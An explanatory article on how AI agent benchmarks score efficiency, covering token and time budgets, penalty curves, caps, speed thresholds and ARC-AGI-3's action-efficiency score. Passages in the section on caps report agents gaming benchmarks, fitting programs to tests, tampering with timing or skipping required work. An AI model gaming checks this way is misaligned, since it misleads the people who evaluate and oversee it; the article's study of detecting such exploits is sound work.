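Testing at a single time limit gives only one point on the curve of score against time. Cole and colleagues measured more of the curve by running six models on 26 engineering tasks, with limits from 1/128 of each task's full time (4 to 18 hours) up to all of it. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. They were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 54.6 to 44.2 at the full limit. This resembles the reversal in RE-Bench, although this study had no human participants. Astra used nearly all of the time at every limit, while Fable stopped earlier but gained more from each doubling of the time limit when the limits were longer.

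The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found in 2026 that small token budgets can hide what agents are able to do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved around 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. On two software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a low limit also makes progress look slower. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the last score is only a lower bound. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

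AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed token budget also affects the longest tasks most. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. The limit therefore lowers estimates of how long a task agents can manage. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of leading models, at a success rate of 80%, from about 2 hours to 14. Large budgets can be expensive. In AISI's tests with the security company Irregular, a run cost under $1 on easier challenges but close to $100 on some of the hardest.

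Curves for people and agents can share an axis if that axis measures money. METR (2026) defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two frequent contributors gave answers implying that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

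The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, the point at which an agent's improvement of about 1.2% matches what the same money would buy from a person. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. The dollar figures are rough because the human curve is based largely on two interviews. METR expects comparisons between models to be more reliable, since an error in the human curve affects every model. The method also requires agents to stop finding improvements sooner than people do. If an agent stayed ahead of people at every budget, the curves would never cross and it would have no expenditure horizon.

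### Steps, time, tokens or money

Suppose agent E reasons for an hour and then completes a task in 10 steps, while agent F completes it in one minute and 50 steps. A person paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes and 20 steps. E writes 200,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, and F writes 3,000. Each step adds a screenshot of 1,000 tokens, and both agents read all their screenshots so far at every step, so E reads 55,000 tokens in total and F reads 1,275,000. Tokens cost $1 per million to read and $10 per million to write.

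| Unit | Person | Agent E | Agent F | E's efficiency ratio | F's efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 10 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Time | 10 min | 60 min | 1 min | 0.17 | 10 |
| Tokens written | none | 200,000 | 3,000 | none | none |
| Tokens read and written | none | 255,000 | 1,278,000 | none | none |
| Money | $10.00 | $2.06 | $1.31 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

Agent E takes fewer steps than the person but more time, while agent F takes more steps but less time. Which agent uses fewer tokens depends on whether the count includes the tokens they read.

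Real agents differ in similar ways. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran many agents on 50 OSWorld tasks with the same infrastructure. Three of them tied at 91.6%, with these averages per task:

| Agent and reasoning setting | Seconds | Actions | Batches of actions | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 127 | 19.9 | 7.1 | 2,060 | $0.71 |
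| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 127 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 1,564 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 136 | 26.9 | 19.9 | 3,735 | $0.66 |

Astra and Gemini are equal in time and actions. Astra uses fewer than half as many batches as Gemini but costs more than six times as much.

Counting steps is fair when people and agents act through the same interface, and the count doesn't depend on the speed of the computers running the model. It suits the games of ARC-AGI-3, in which each action is a move. But the count leaves out thinking, so an hour of reasoning adds nothing to it. Where the rules are loose, an agent can also lower its count by sending several actions in one batch, or by writing a short program that does the work of a hundred clicks, and counting either as one step.

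Time matters most to someone waiting for a result, and it means the same for people and machines. But it depends heavily on serving speed. Faster chips could halve E's hour without changing any of its decisions. Aggarwal and colleagues note that their times reflect the conditions of the model providers' services at the time of testing. Time also depends on the harness. Standard desktop test software pauses for two seconds after each action. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster version, which cut the desktop's share of the time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3 for Astra on its low setting. But total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, partly because Astra received screenshots before the applications had responded and had to look again. A developer can also save time by running many copies of an agent at once and keeping the best result. RE-Bench removes this advantage by adding up the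 hours of all the attempts.

Token counts don't depend on serving speed, but people have no token count, so there is no human baseline to divide by. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that once an agent uses tools, its total time includes the time the tools take and is no longer proportional to the tokens it writes. An agent could start a ten-hour computation with a few dozen tokens. Token prices also differ between models. In OWE-Bench, Astra used 89 million tokens per attempt and Fable 5.2 used 211 million, but Astra cost $235 and Fable $105. Astra scored higher at every token count its runs reached, while the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest at every cost from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt.

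Money is the best unit for deciding whether to pay a person or an agent for a piece of work, because it can cover wages as well as tokens, tools and computers. But the comparison is complete only if it includes every cost. The OWE-Bench figures leave out hardware, although seven of the tasks use a graphics processor. In METR's speedrun tests, the computers used for experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. An agent's cost also changes when prices do, even if the agent stays the same. If the provider charged a tenth of the usual price for text that the model had already read, F's cost would fall from $1.31 to about $0.20.

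The human cost in the ratio depends on the wage. At $15 an hour instead of $60, the person in the example costs $2.50, and the ratios of E and F fall to 1.2 and 1.9. Their order on this task stays the same, but in an average over many tasks the wages act as weights. If two tasks take people the same time and cost the agent the same amount, a task with a human wage of $150 an hour contributes ten times as much to an uncapped average as one with a wage of $15.

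## Penalty curves, caps and thresholds

A penalty curve converts each task's efficiency ratio into points. The choice of curve matters most for agents that succeed slowly. The table shows how many points each of three curves gives for finishing a task with 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the human's effort.

| Effort compared with the human | Linear ratio | Squared ratio | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
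| 1× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2× | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 5× | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 10× | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Doubling the effort halves the linear score and quarters the squared score, but subtracts only 0.12 points from the logarithmic one. A run that takes ten times the human's effort scores 60 times as high on the logarithmic curve as on the squared curve.

### A logarithm for running times

The logarithmic curve comes from the International Planning Competition, which began in 1998. Its entrants are planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, such as solving a Rubik's Cube. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, describe the scoring of the agile track, which rewards speed and ignores the quality of the plan. A planner has 300 seconds for each problem. It scores 1 if it finishes within a second, 0 if it doesn't solve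 the problem, and otherwise

score = 1 − log T / log 300,

where T is its time in seconds. One second therefore takes the place of the human baseline in the table. The score falls to 0.5 at about 17 seconds, the square root of 300, and reaches 0 at the time limit.

Taitler and colleagues justify the logarithm by saying that the difficulty of planning problems grows exponentially. A slightly larger puzzle can take many times as long to solve, so a planner's times may range from under a second to several minutes. A linear ratio would make the score depend almost entirely on the easiest problems. With a baseline of one second, slowing from 1 second to 2 would lower the score by 0.5 points, while slowing from 100 seconds to 200 would lower it by 0.005. On the logarithmic curve, either slowdown would lower it by 0.12.

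The formula has been fairly stable. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that the 2023 contest kept the rules of 2018, and the competition again included an agile track for numeric problems in 2026. The curve also depends on the time limit, which varies. The International Planning Competition's *Proceedings of the Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Track* (2023) give the same formula with a limit of 1,800 seconds, which moves the half-credit point to about 42 seconds. *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (2025), which compares many versions of a machine-learning planner, uses a limit of 60 seconds, so half credit comes at just under 8 seconds.

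Changing the time limit can reverse a ranking even when the planners perform exactly as before. Suppose one planner solves one of two problems in one second and fails the other, while a slower planner solves both in 20 seconds each. The faster planner leads by 1.00 to 0.95 with a limit of 300 seconds, but the slower one leads by 1.20 to 1.00 with a limit of 1,800 seconds.

A time curve can also rank a planner above one that solves more problems. In *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, one version solved 440 problems and scored 383.94, while another solved 444 and scored 375.88. A designer who wants to avoid this can rank by success first and use speed only to break ties. The *International Epistemic Planning Competition*, a 2026 track for problems about what different agents know, takes a similar approach, ranking planners first by the number of correct solutions, then by the range of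 problems they can handle, and last by their use of time and memory. Speed cannot make up for a missing solution under such a rule, which suits a young field where many planners still handle only some of the problems.

### Curves that favour uneven agents

The squared ratio is convex, meaning its curve bends upward, so each further gain in the efficiency ratio earns more points than the last. The logarithmic score is concave, meaning its curve bends downward, so each further gain earns fewer points.

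By Jensen's inequality, if a convex curve converts each task's ratio into a score, the average score is at least as high as the score for the average ratio. Suppose one agent has ratios of 1 and 0 on two tasks and another has 0.5 on both, so their average ratios are equal. After squaring, the uneven agent averages 0.50 and the even agent 0.25. A concave curve has the opposite effect. With a square root, the uneven agent still averages 0.50, but the even agent averages 0.71.

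For squaring, the size of the advantage has an exact formula:

mean squared ratio = (mean ratio)² + variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the ratios from their mean. In the four-task example, Agent A has the same ratio everywhere, so its variance is zero and its score is 0.5², or 0.25. Agent B's score is 0.525² + 0.227, or 0.5025, and nearly half of that comes from its unevenness. Squaring raises B's score from 1.05 times A's to 2.01 times A's.

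The effect can be strong enough to decide between agents with very different average ratios. Suppose the baseline is again one second, and planner G solves one problem in 1 second and another in 100 seconds, while planner H solves both in 5 seconds.

| Curve | Planner G | Planner H | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ratio | 0.505 | 0.20 | G |
| Squared ratio | 0.50 | 0.04 | G |
| Logarithmic score | 0.60 | 0.72 | H |

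G's second result earns almost nothing on the first two curves, but its perfect first result is enough to beat H. The logarithmic curve gives H most of the available credit for its two reasonably quick solutions.

A curve can bend upward or downward depending on what is on the horizontal axis. The linear ratio is a straight line when plotted against itself but convex when plotted against the number of steps, which is why averaging the ratios gave a higher score than averaging the steps for the agent that took 10 steps in one run and 30 in another. The planning score is concave against the ratio but convex against time. Solving one problem in 2 seconds and another in 38 earns an average of 0.62, while solving both in 20 seconds each earns 0.47. All three curves therefore give uneven times a higher average score than even times with the same mean, and the effect is strongest for the squared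 ratio.

The curve also affects which tasks developers have reason to improve. On the squared curve, cutting an agent's effort from ten times the human's to five times gains 0.03 points, while cutting it from twice the human's to the same amount gains 0.75. Developers therefore gain more by improving tasks that the agent already does well. On the logarithmic curve, both improvements gain 0.12, so developers can work on whichever is easier. Squaring makes sense if a slow success is nearly useless, for example when a customer is waiting on the phone. It makes less sense for overnight work, where an agent that takes twice as long may be just as good.

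### Pass marks for speed

A threshold gives full credit above a pass mark and none below it. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, used thresholds to score kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. They gave language models 250 pieces of machine-learning code in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and asked for faster versions. A kernel's speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. Their measure is

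fast_p = the share of tasks where the kernel is correct and its speedup is greater than p.

With p = 0, the measure is the share of kernels that are correct, and with p = 1 it is the share that are correct and faster than PyTorch. Ouyang and colleagues wanted one measure to compare a model that writes a few very fast kernels with one that writes many slow ones.

Any single threshold discards most of the information about speed. Under fast_1, a speedup of 1.01 counts as much as a speedup of 100, and a correct kernel with a speedup of 0.99 counts the same as one that crashes. Small changes in conditions can also move results across the threshold. Kernels that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote for one group of tasks beat PyTorch 36% of the time on one graphics processor and 47% on another.

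*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sets its pass mark relative to a human expert's speedup. Its 102 tasks come from cases in which developers made real software faster, including the data libraries NumPy and pandas. The agent gets the old version of the code and a speed test, and must make the code faster without changing its results. OPT_p is the share of tasks where the agent's program is correct and reaches at least a fraction p of the expert's speedup; p is normally 0.95. Suppose the old program takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 20. The agent passes if its program is correct and takes 21.05 seconds or less. A program that takes 22 seconds fails, although it is more than four times as fast as the original, and a correct program that takes 2 seconds gets the same score as one that takes 21.

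The choice of p also changes how far apart the agents appear. In the original tests, Claude 4.0 produced correct programs on 70% of tasks and OpenAI's o4-mini on 45%. At the 95% threshold, both scored below 5%, so the gap between them shrank from 25 percentage points to less than 5. The high threshold did leave room for later models to improve. GSO (2025), an update from the benchmark's team, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%.

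Reporting results at many thresholds restores much of the lost information. Ouyang and colleagues plot fast_p over a range of values, and the GSO leaderboard does the same for OPT_p. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit. It tested agents on speeding up 12 programs that were correct but slow, and ran Claude Opus 4.7 in two harnesses, OpenCode and Claude Code. The table counts the programs on which Opus 4.7 exceeded a given speedup in each harness.

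| Speedup greater than | Opus 4.7 in OpenCode | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 15 | 3 | 2 |

The table shows how much a single threshold can leave out, since a designer who reported only one row could declare a tie or a win for either harness. It is weak evidence about which harness is better, because the two differ by at most one program in each row and each ran every program only once.

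If fast_p is plotted against p, the area under the whole curve equals the mean speedup, with incorrect programs counted as zero. The area up to p = c equals the mean with each speedup capped at c. For example, if an agent's only two programs are correct and have speedups of 2 and 6, the curve stays at 100% up to p = 2 and at 50% from there to p = 6. The total area is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, which is the mean of 2 and 6. The area up to p = 3 is 2.5, which is the mean of 2 and 3 because the cap reduces the 6 to 3.

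The curve still doesn't show the speedup on each task. On a text-processing program, for example, Opus achieved a speedup of 23.5 in OpenCode and only 1.04 in Claude Code. A developer choosing a harness for that kind of work would need the individual results.

### Measuring against a hardware limit

A graphics processor can perform only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. These two limits allow designers to estimate the shortest possible running time for a kernel, whatever any human has achieved. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, did this for 235 kernels on NVIDIA's B200 processor. They take the larger of two times:

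- the number of calculations divided by the processor's peak calculation rate
- the amount of data divided by its peak rate of data transfer.

They call this the "speed of light", which gives the benchmark the first part of its name.

The score compares a kernel with both this limit and a baseline program:

score = (baseline time − limit) / ((kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)).

A kernel as slow as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose the limit is 50 units of time and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that takes 75 scores 50/(25 + 50), or 0.67. Going from 100 to 75 therefore gains 0.17, while going from 75 to 50 gains 0.33, although both remove the same amount of time. The score falls gradually for kernels slower than the baseline. One that takes 200 scores 0.25, and a correct kernel's score never quite reaches zero. An incorrect kernel scores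 zero, and the overall result is the arithmetic mean of the scores on all problems.

The formula places each result on a scale between two points, the baseline and the limit, and applies a convex curve. If g is the share of the gap between them that the kernel closes, the score equals 1/(2 − g). The formula therefore favours uneven agents, as squaring does, but less strongly. An agent that closes the whole gap on one problem and none of it on another averages 0.75, while an agent that closes half the gap on both averages 0.67. When Lin and colleagues had an AI system optimise all the kernels, its median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap.

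They introduced the score because speedup says little about how much improvement remains. Across the kernels from their AI system, the correlation between the speedup over PyTorch and the remaining distance from the limit was only 0.10, measured on logarithmic scales. Here the distance is the kernel's running time divided by the limit. The weak correlation is easier to understand from a simple identity:

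speedup × remaining distance = starting distance.

A large speedup may mean that the agent did excellent work or that the original PyTorch program was very slow. If the PyTorch program takes 4 times as long as the limit, no kernel can achieve a speedup greater than 4. If it takes 200 times as long, a kernel can achieve a speedup of 10 and still take 20 times as long as the limit.

Speedup is still informative about the share of the gap that an agent closes. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two, compared with 0.98 for their own score. The 0.98 is weak evidence for the score because the score is calculated from nearly the same information as the share. With PyTorch as the baseline, the score equals 1/(2 − g).

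A high score also doesn't guarantee that a kernel is near the hardware limit. If the limit is 1, the baseline takes 100 and a kernel takes 10, the kernel has closed 91% of the gap and scores 0.92, although it takes ten times as long as the hardware limit. A faster baseline lowers the score, so the same kernel scores 0.68 if the baseline takes 20. Lin and colleagues plan to use their AI system's kernels as the baselines for future tests and to replace them as better ones appear. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but an unchanged kernel's score will fall each time the baseline improves.

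### The case for caps

The hardware limit is a natural cap because a genuine result should not exceed it. Most raw measures have no such limit, so the designer has to choose a cap or let a single task add any amount to the overall score. A cap makes the curve bend concavely, so it favours agents that perform evenly across tasks. ARC-AGI-3 combines a squared ratio, which favours agents with uneven performance, with a cap, which limits how much they gain.

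The main practical argument for caps is that extreme values are often errors or exploits, meaning programs that get a good result by taking advantage of the test without doing the intended work. In the first round of PERFOPT-Bench, a few agents produced speedups far larger than any that Cui and colleagues later verified. When the researchers examined the agents' work, they found that some agents had fitted their programs to the benchmark's tests instead of making them faster in general. They concluded that raw speedup is unsafe as a benchmark score.

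Over the 12 tasks, Opus 4.7 had a mean verified speedup of 9.99 in OpenCode and 9.78 in Claude Code. A single false speedup of 1,000 would add about 83 to either mean, more than eight times the verified mean itself. If each task's speedup were capped at 10, the false result could add at most 0.83.

Exploits are also common enough to matter. In SOL-ExecBench, automatic checks and an AI judge flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Some interfered with the timing, some avoided repeating work that the test required, and others used less precise arithmetic than the task called for. This figure supports caps less directly than the extreme values in PERFOPT-Bench, because it counts all flagged submissions, whatever the size of their apparent gains. Less precise arithmetic, for example, may produce an ordinary speedup that a cap wouldn't affect.

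A cap also leaves an exploit with the highest available score, so removing the exploit requires an inspection. Cui and colleagues discarded the suspect results, tightened the task rules and tested the agents again. If an agent still had no valid result, they left its entry blank. The GSO leaderboard now has a second column of scores, adjusted by a system that compares each agent's changes with the expert's solution and the tests. A demanding threshold can also help. Shetty and Jain (2025) found fewer exploits as they raised the required speedup, because most relied on crude tricks that didn't match the expert's improvement.

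Inspection has its own difficulties because engineers often specialise a program for the work it will do, which can be good practice. Cui and colleagues note that the same change may be a valid optimisation for one workload and an exploit on another, so they relied on expert judgement for borderline cases. They count an improvement as genuine if it would remain after the designers replaced the test data with equivalent data. The rule is sensible, but applying it takes far more work than imposing a cap.

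### What caps hide

Some extreme results are real. Shetty and colleagues describe a task in which o4-mini changed a program to read only the essential information from image files, so its running time grew in proportion to the size of the problem rather than to the square of that size. The human developer had added only a simple check. Under the 95% threshold, the agent's much better solution received the same score as one that barely matched the human's, so the researchers keep the raw speedup as a secondary measure.

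A cap can also reverse a ranking even when every result is valid. Without a cap, Opus 4.7 had a higher mean speedup in OpenCode than in Claude Code, 9.99 to 9.78. Capping each program's speedup at 10 would put Claude Code ahead, 7.43 to 7.25. Much of the change comes from the text-processing program, where OpenCode's lead would shrink from 22.4 to 9.0. These speedups were verified, so the cap would discard real differences.

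A cap hides more differences between agents as they improve. If a benchmark caps the efficiency ratio at 1, an agent that matches the human on every task gets a perfect total, and so does one that needs a tenth of the human's steps. The benchmark can still show whether agents have reached human efficiency, but it can't rank those that have passed it. Raising the cap to 2 or 10 delays this problem but lets an agent make up for more failures with tasks it completes in few steps.

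Even a cap based on physics can be wrong. Lin and colleagues calculate a minimum time from the sizes of the arrays a kernel processes, without looking at their values. If the data contain many repeated values, a kernel might legitimately skip some work and finish sooner than this limit. They therefore treat any result beyond the limit as a reason to check both the kernel and the limit.

A logarithm is a compromise between a hard cap and no cap. On a logarithmic scale, a speedup of 1,000 counts three times as much as a speedup of 10, rather than 100 times as much, so outliers have less influence but real improvements still raise the score. Designers can also publish the capped and uncapped totals together. Where the two disagree, as they do for Opus 4.7 in its two harnesses, the individual task scores show which results cause the disagreement and are worth inspecting first.

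## ARC-AGI-3's human efficiency score worked through

ARC-AGI-3 combines a squared penalty curve with two caps and weights that rise with each level. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the benchmark for the ARC Prize Foundation, which released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions or stated goal, so they have to work out the rules and what counts as winning by pressing keys or clicking on cells and seeing what changes. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its yearly contest.

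*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) calls its total score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). RHAE is based on Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation score, but changes almost every part of it.

### From actions to a total

An action is a move that the game receives, such as a key press or a click. Reasoning and tool calls don't count. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed it. If an even number of players completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts, so with four players it is the third-lowest count.

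Let h be this baseline and a the agent's number of actions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current documentation, a completed level scores

s = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15,

and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The score for a game with n levels is a weighted average in which each level's number is its weight:

game score = (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

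If the agent completes only the first k of a game's n levels, a second cap limits its score for that game to (1 + 2 + … + k)/(1 + 2 + … + n). The total score is the unweighted mean of the game scores.

The foundation compares actions level by level because levels differ in length. In the game vc33, people need fewer than 5 actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. If it added up the actions for the whole game, an agent that wasted 5 actions on the sixth level would lose as much as one that used twice as many actions as a person on the first.

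Early levels have low weights because they serve as tutorials and because luck is sometimes enough to pass them. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts. In the foundation's example of a five-level game, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score. The public games have between six and ten levels, so the last level counts for 29% of the score in the shortest games and 18% in the longest.

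The level cap limits how much a shortcut can raise the average. Suppose people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds an exploit that takes 2. The ratio is 10 and its square is 100, so without either cap, this result on the first of five levels would give a game score of at least 667%. The second cap, on the whole game, stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others quickly. An agent that reaches the level cap on the first four of five levels but fails to finish the fifth would score 76.7% without the game cap. With it, the score is limited to 10/15, or 66.7%.

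Official tests also stop an agent when it has used five times the human action count on a level. Full runs can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the foundation calls the lost credit negligible because a level that takes five times the human's actions scores only 4%. That is true only of the level itself. Agents must play the levels in order, so a stopped agent also loses every later level. Suppose the first level of a five-level game has a human baseline of 10 actions, and an agent needs 60 to complete it but matches the human on the other four levels. It would score 93.5% without the stop and 0% with it. The people who set the baseline had a time limit but no limit on actions.

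### Five levels with a baseline of ten

Suppose a game has five levels and the human baseline is 10 actions on each. An agent takes 10, 20, 10 and 40 actions on the first four levels and fails the fifth.

| Level | Agent's actions | Efficiency ratio | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3/15 | 20.0% |
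| 4 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4/15 | 1.7% |
| 5 | failed | 0 | 0 | 5/15 | 0% |

The game score is 31.7%. Linear ratios with the same weights would give 40%, and squared ratios without the weights would give 46.3%. The agent completed 80% of the levels.

Because of the squaring, a slow success earns little more than a failure. The agent lost 25 points by taking 40 actions on level 4, and it would have lost 26.7 by failing the level. Halving its actions on level 2 would add 10 points, while halving them on level 4 would add only 5, although level 4 has twice the weight.

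Neither cap affects this agent, but the level cap can greatly affect a better agent's score, and published descriptions of it differ. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, so the highest possible level score is 1.15², or 1.32. The documentation's rule squares first and then caps the level score at 1.15. Suppose an agent reaches the cap on levels 1 to 4 and takes twice the human count on level 5. Its score is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 85%, under the documentation's rule and 96.5% under the paper's formula.

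The documentation's version is probably the one in use. The paper's own text gives a range of 0% to 115% for level scores, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which tests an agent called SARBLOH on the public games, also gives 115% as the maximum. Under the documentation's version, an agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the human, compared with 13% fewer under the paper's formula.

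### The people behind the baseline

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person had one attempt at a game, with no instructions, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Participants earned a fee for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The bonus didn't depend on using few actions, so the baselines may include moves that people could easily have avoided.

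About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, which does not require most attempts to succeed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished r11l, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

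The same publication announced a revision of the score in April 2026. Until then, the baseline on each level was the second-best person's result, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules, for separate reasons. It moved the baseline to the median because, in at least one level, an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one of the fastest people partly reflected luck.

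It raised the level cap to 115% because players who beat the baseline by a wide margin on almost every level could still score below 100%. Suppose a player takes 5 actions on each of the first four levels and 11 on the fifth, and the baseline is 10 actions for every level. Under the old cap, the player scores 94.2%. Under the new one, the surplus from the first four levels makes up for the fifth, and the player scores 100%.

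ARC Prize reported that the two changes together raised scores by about 0.5 percentage points, for both people and AI. The leading models scored less than 1% at the time, so this figure is little help in predicting the effect on stronger agents. If the baseline on every level rose from 8 actions to 10, each level score below the cap would be multiplied by (10/8)², or 1.56. An agent at 0.5% would rise to 0.8%, but one at 40% could rise to 62.5%.

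The new baseline also makes no difference on levels that only two or three people completed, because the median under ARC Prize's rule is still the second-place person. According to the published counts, this applies to the last level of five public games, and last levels have the largest weight.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a typical person wouldn't score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48%. Most of the shortfall probably comes from unfinished games, since people who fail a level don't affect its baseline. In the game sp80, two of the twelve players completed all six levels and at least five got no further than the second. Even if all twelve had matched the baseline on every level they completed, the limit for unfinished games would have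 kept their average below 35%.

People who finish a game usually fall short of 100% too, because their efficient levels don't fully make up for their inefficient ones. A player who takes half the baseline number of actions on some levels and twice the baseline on the others scores 1.15 on each level in the first group and 0.25 on each in the second. These average 0.70 if the two groups have equal weight.

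ARC Prize replies that the baseline reflects "typical proficient human performance" and that its central claim is only that people can solve every game. This is a reasonable defence of 100% as a target. But it means that an agent scoring 50% on the public games would be about level with the average tester, not half as good as an ordinary person.

Critics can also object that squaring makes partial progress look like none. Suppose every game has seven levels and a model completes only the first level of each, using three times as many actions as the human baseline. It completes 14.3% of the levels. The weights reduce this to 3.6%, the efficiency ratio reduces it to 1.2%, and squaring the ratio reduces it to 0.4%. In this example the weights lower the score more than squaring does. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.5%, which is compatible with completing a fair number of early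 levels.

The designers reply that a linear ratio gives too much credit for inefficient play, since an agent that needs twice the human's actions would still earn half the points. They want the score to separate agents that understand a game from agents that try moves until something works. The 2025 trial contest had both kinds. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes an early version of the score that did not square the ratio or weight the levels. Under it, an entry called Fluxonian scored 8.04% by completing 5 levels in 11,890 actions, while Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels but needed 109,108 actions and scored 6.71%. ARC Prize still awarded second place to Blind Squirrel, so the prize order followed levels completed rather than score.

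A steep curve works well for judging whether an agent plays as efficiently as people, but it was a poor way to track progress in 2026, when every model scored near zero. Publishing the share of levels completed beside the score would have served both purposes.

The third objection is that the score doesn't count reasoning. If its harness lets it run code, an agent can write a copy of the game, search through thousands of moves in the copy, and play only the best sequence. SARBLOH works roughly this way. The foundation answers that it wants to measure how much experience an agent needs to learn something new, and that actions are a unit that applies to both people and machines. The score doesn't count human thinking either, though people have a time limit of 30 minutes per game. The leaderboard shows the cost of each run on a separate axis, so readers can still see the computing effort.

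This answer is convincing when an agent has no tools but weaker when it can run programs, because the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize accepts this point and treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

### Scores under two harnesses

At launch in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models. The table lists some of the highest scores since then on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation reserves for testing commercial models. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July results and the November results in the last column come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

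| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features offered by the model's developer. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it becomes long.

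Which of the two November models scores higher depends on the harness. On the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter. Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably came from the Provider Adapter too, because its Standard score was 79%.

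ARC Prize added the second harness after a dispute with OpenAI. In July, OpenAI pointed out that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach without special settings for each provider keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

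Both sides have a good argument. The Standard harness holds conditions constant, which is useful for comparing models. But human testers could remember their reasoning from the previous move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which they set the baseline. It is also closer to how customers use these models.

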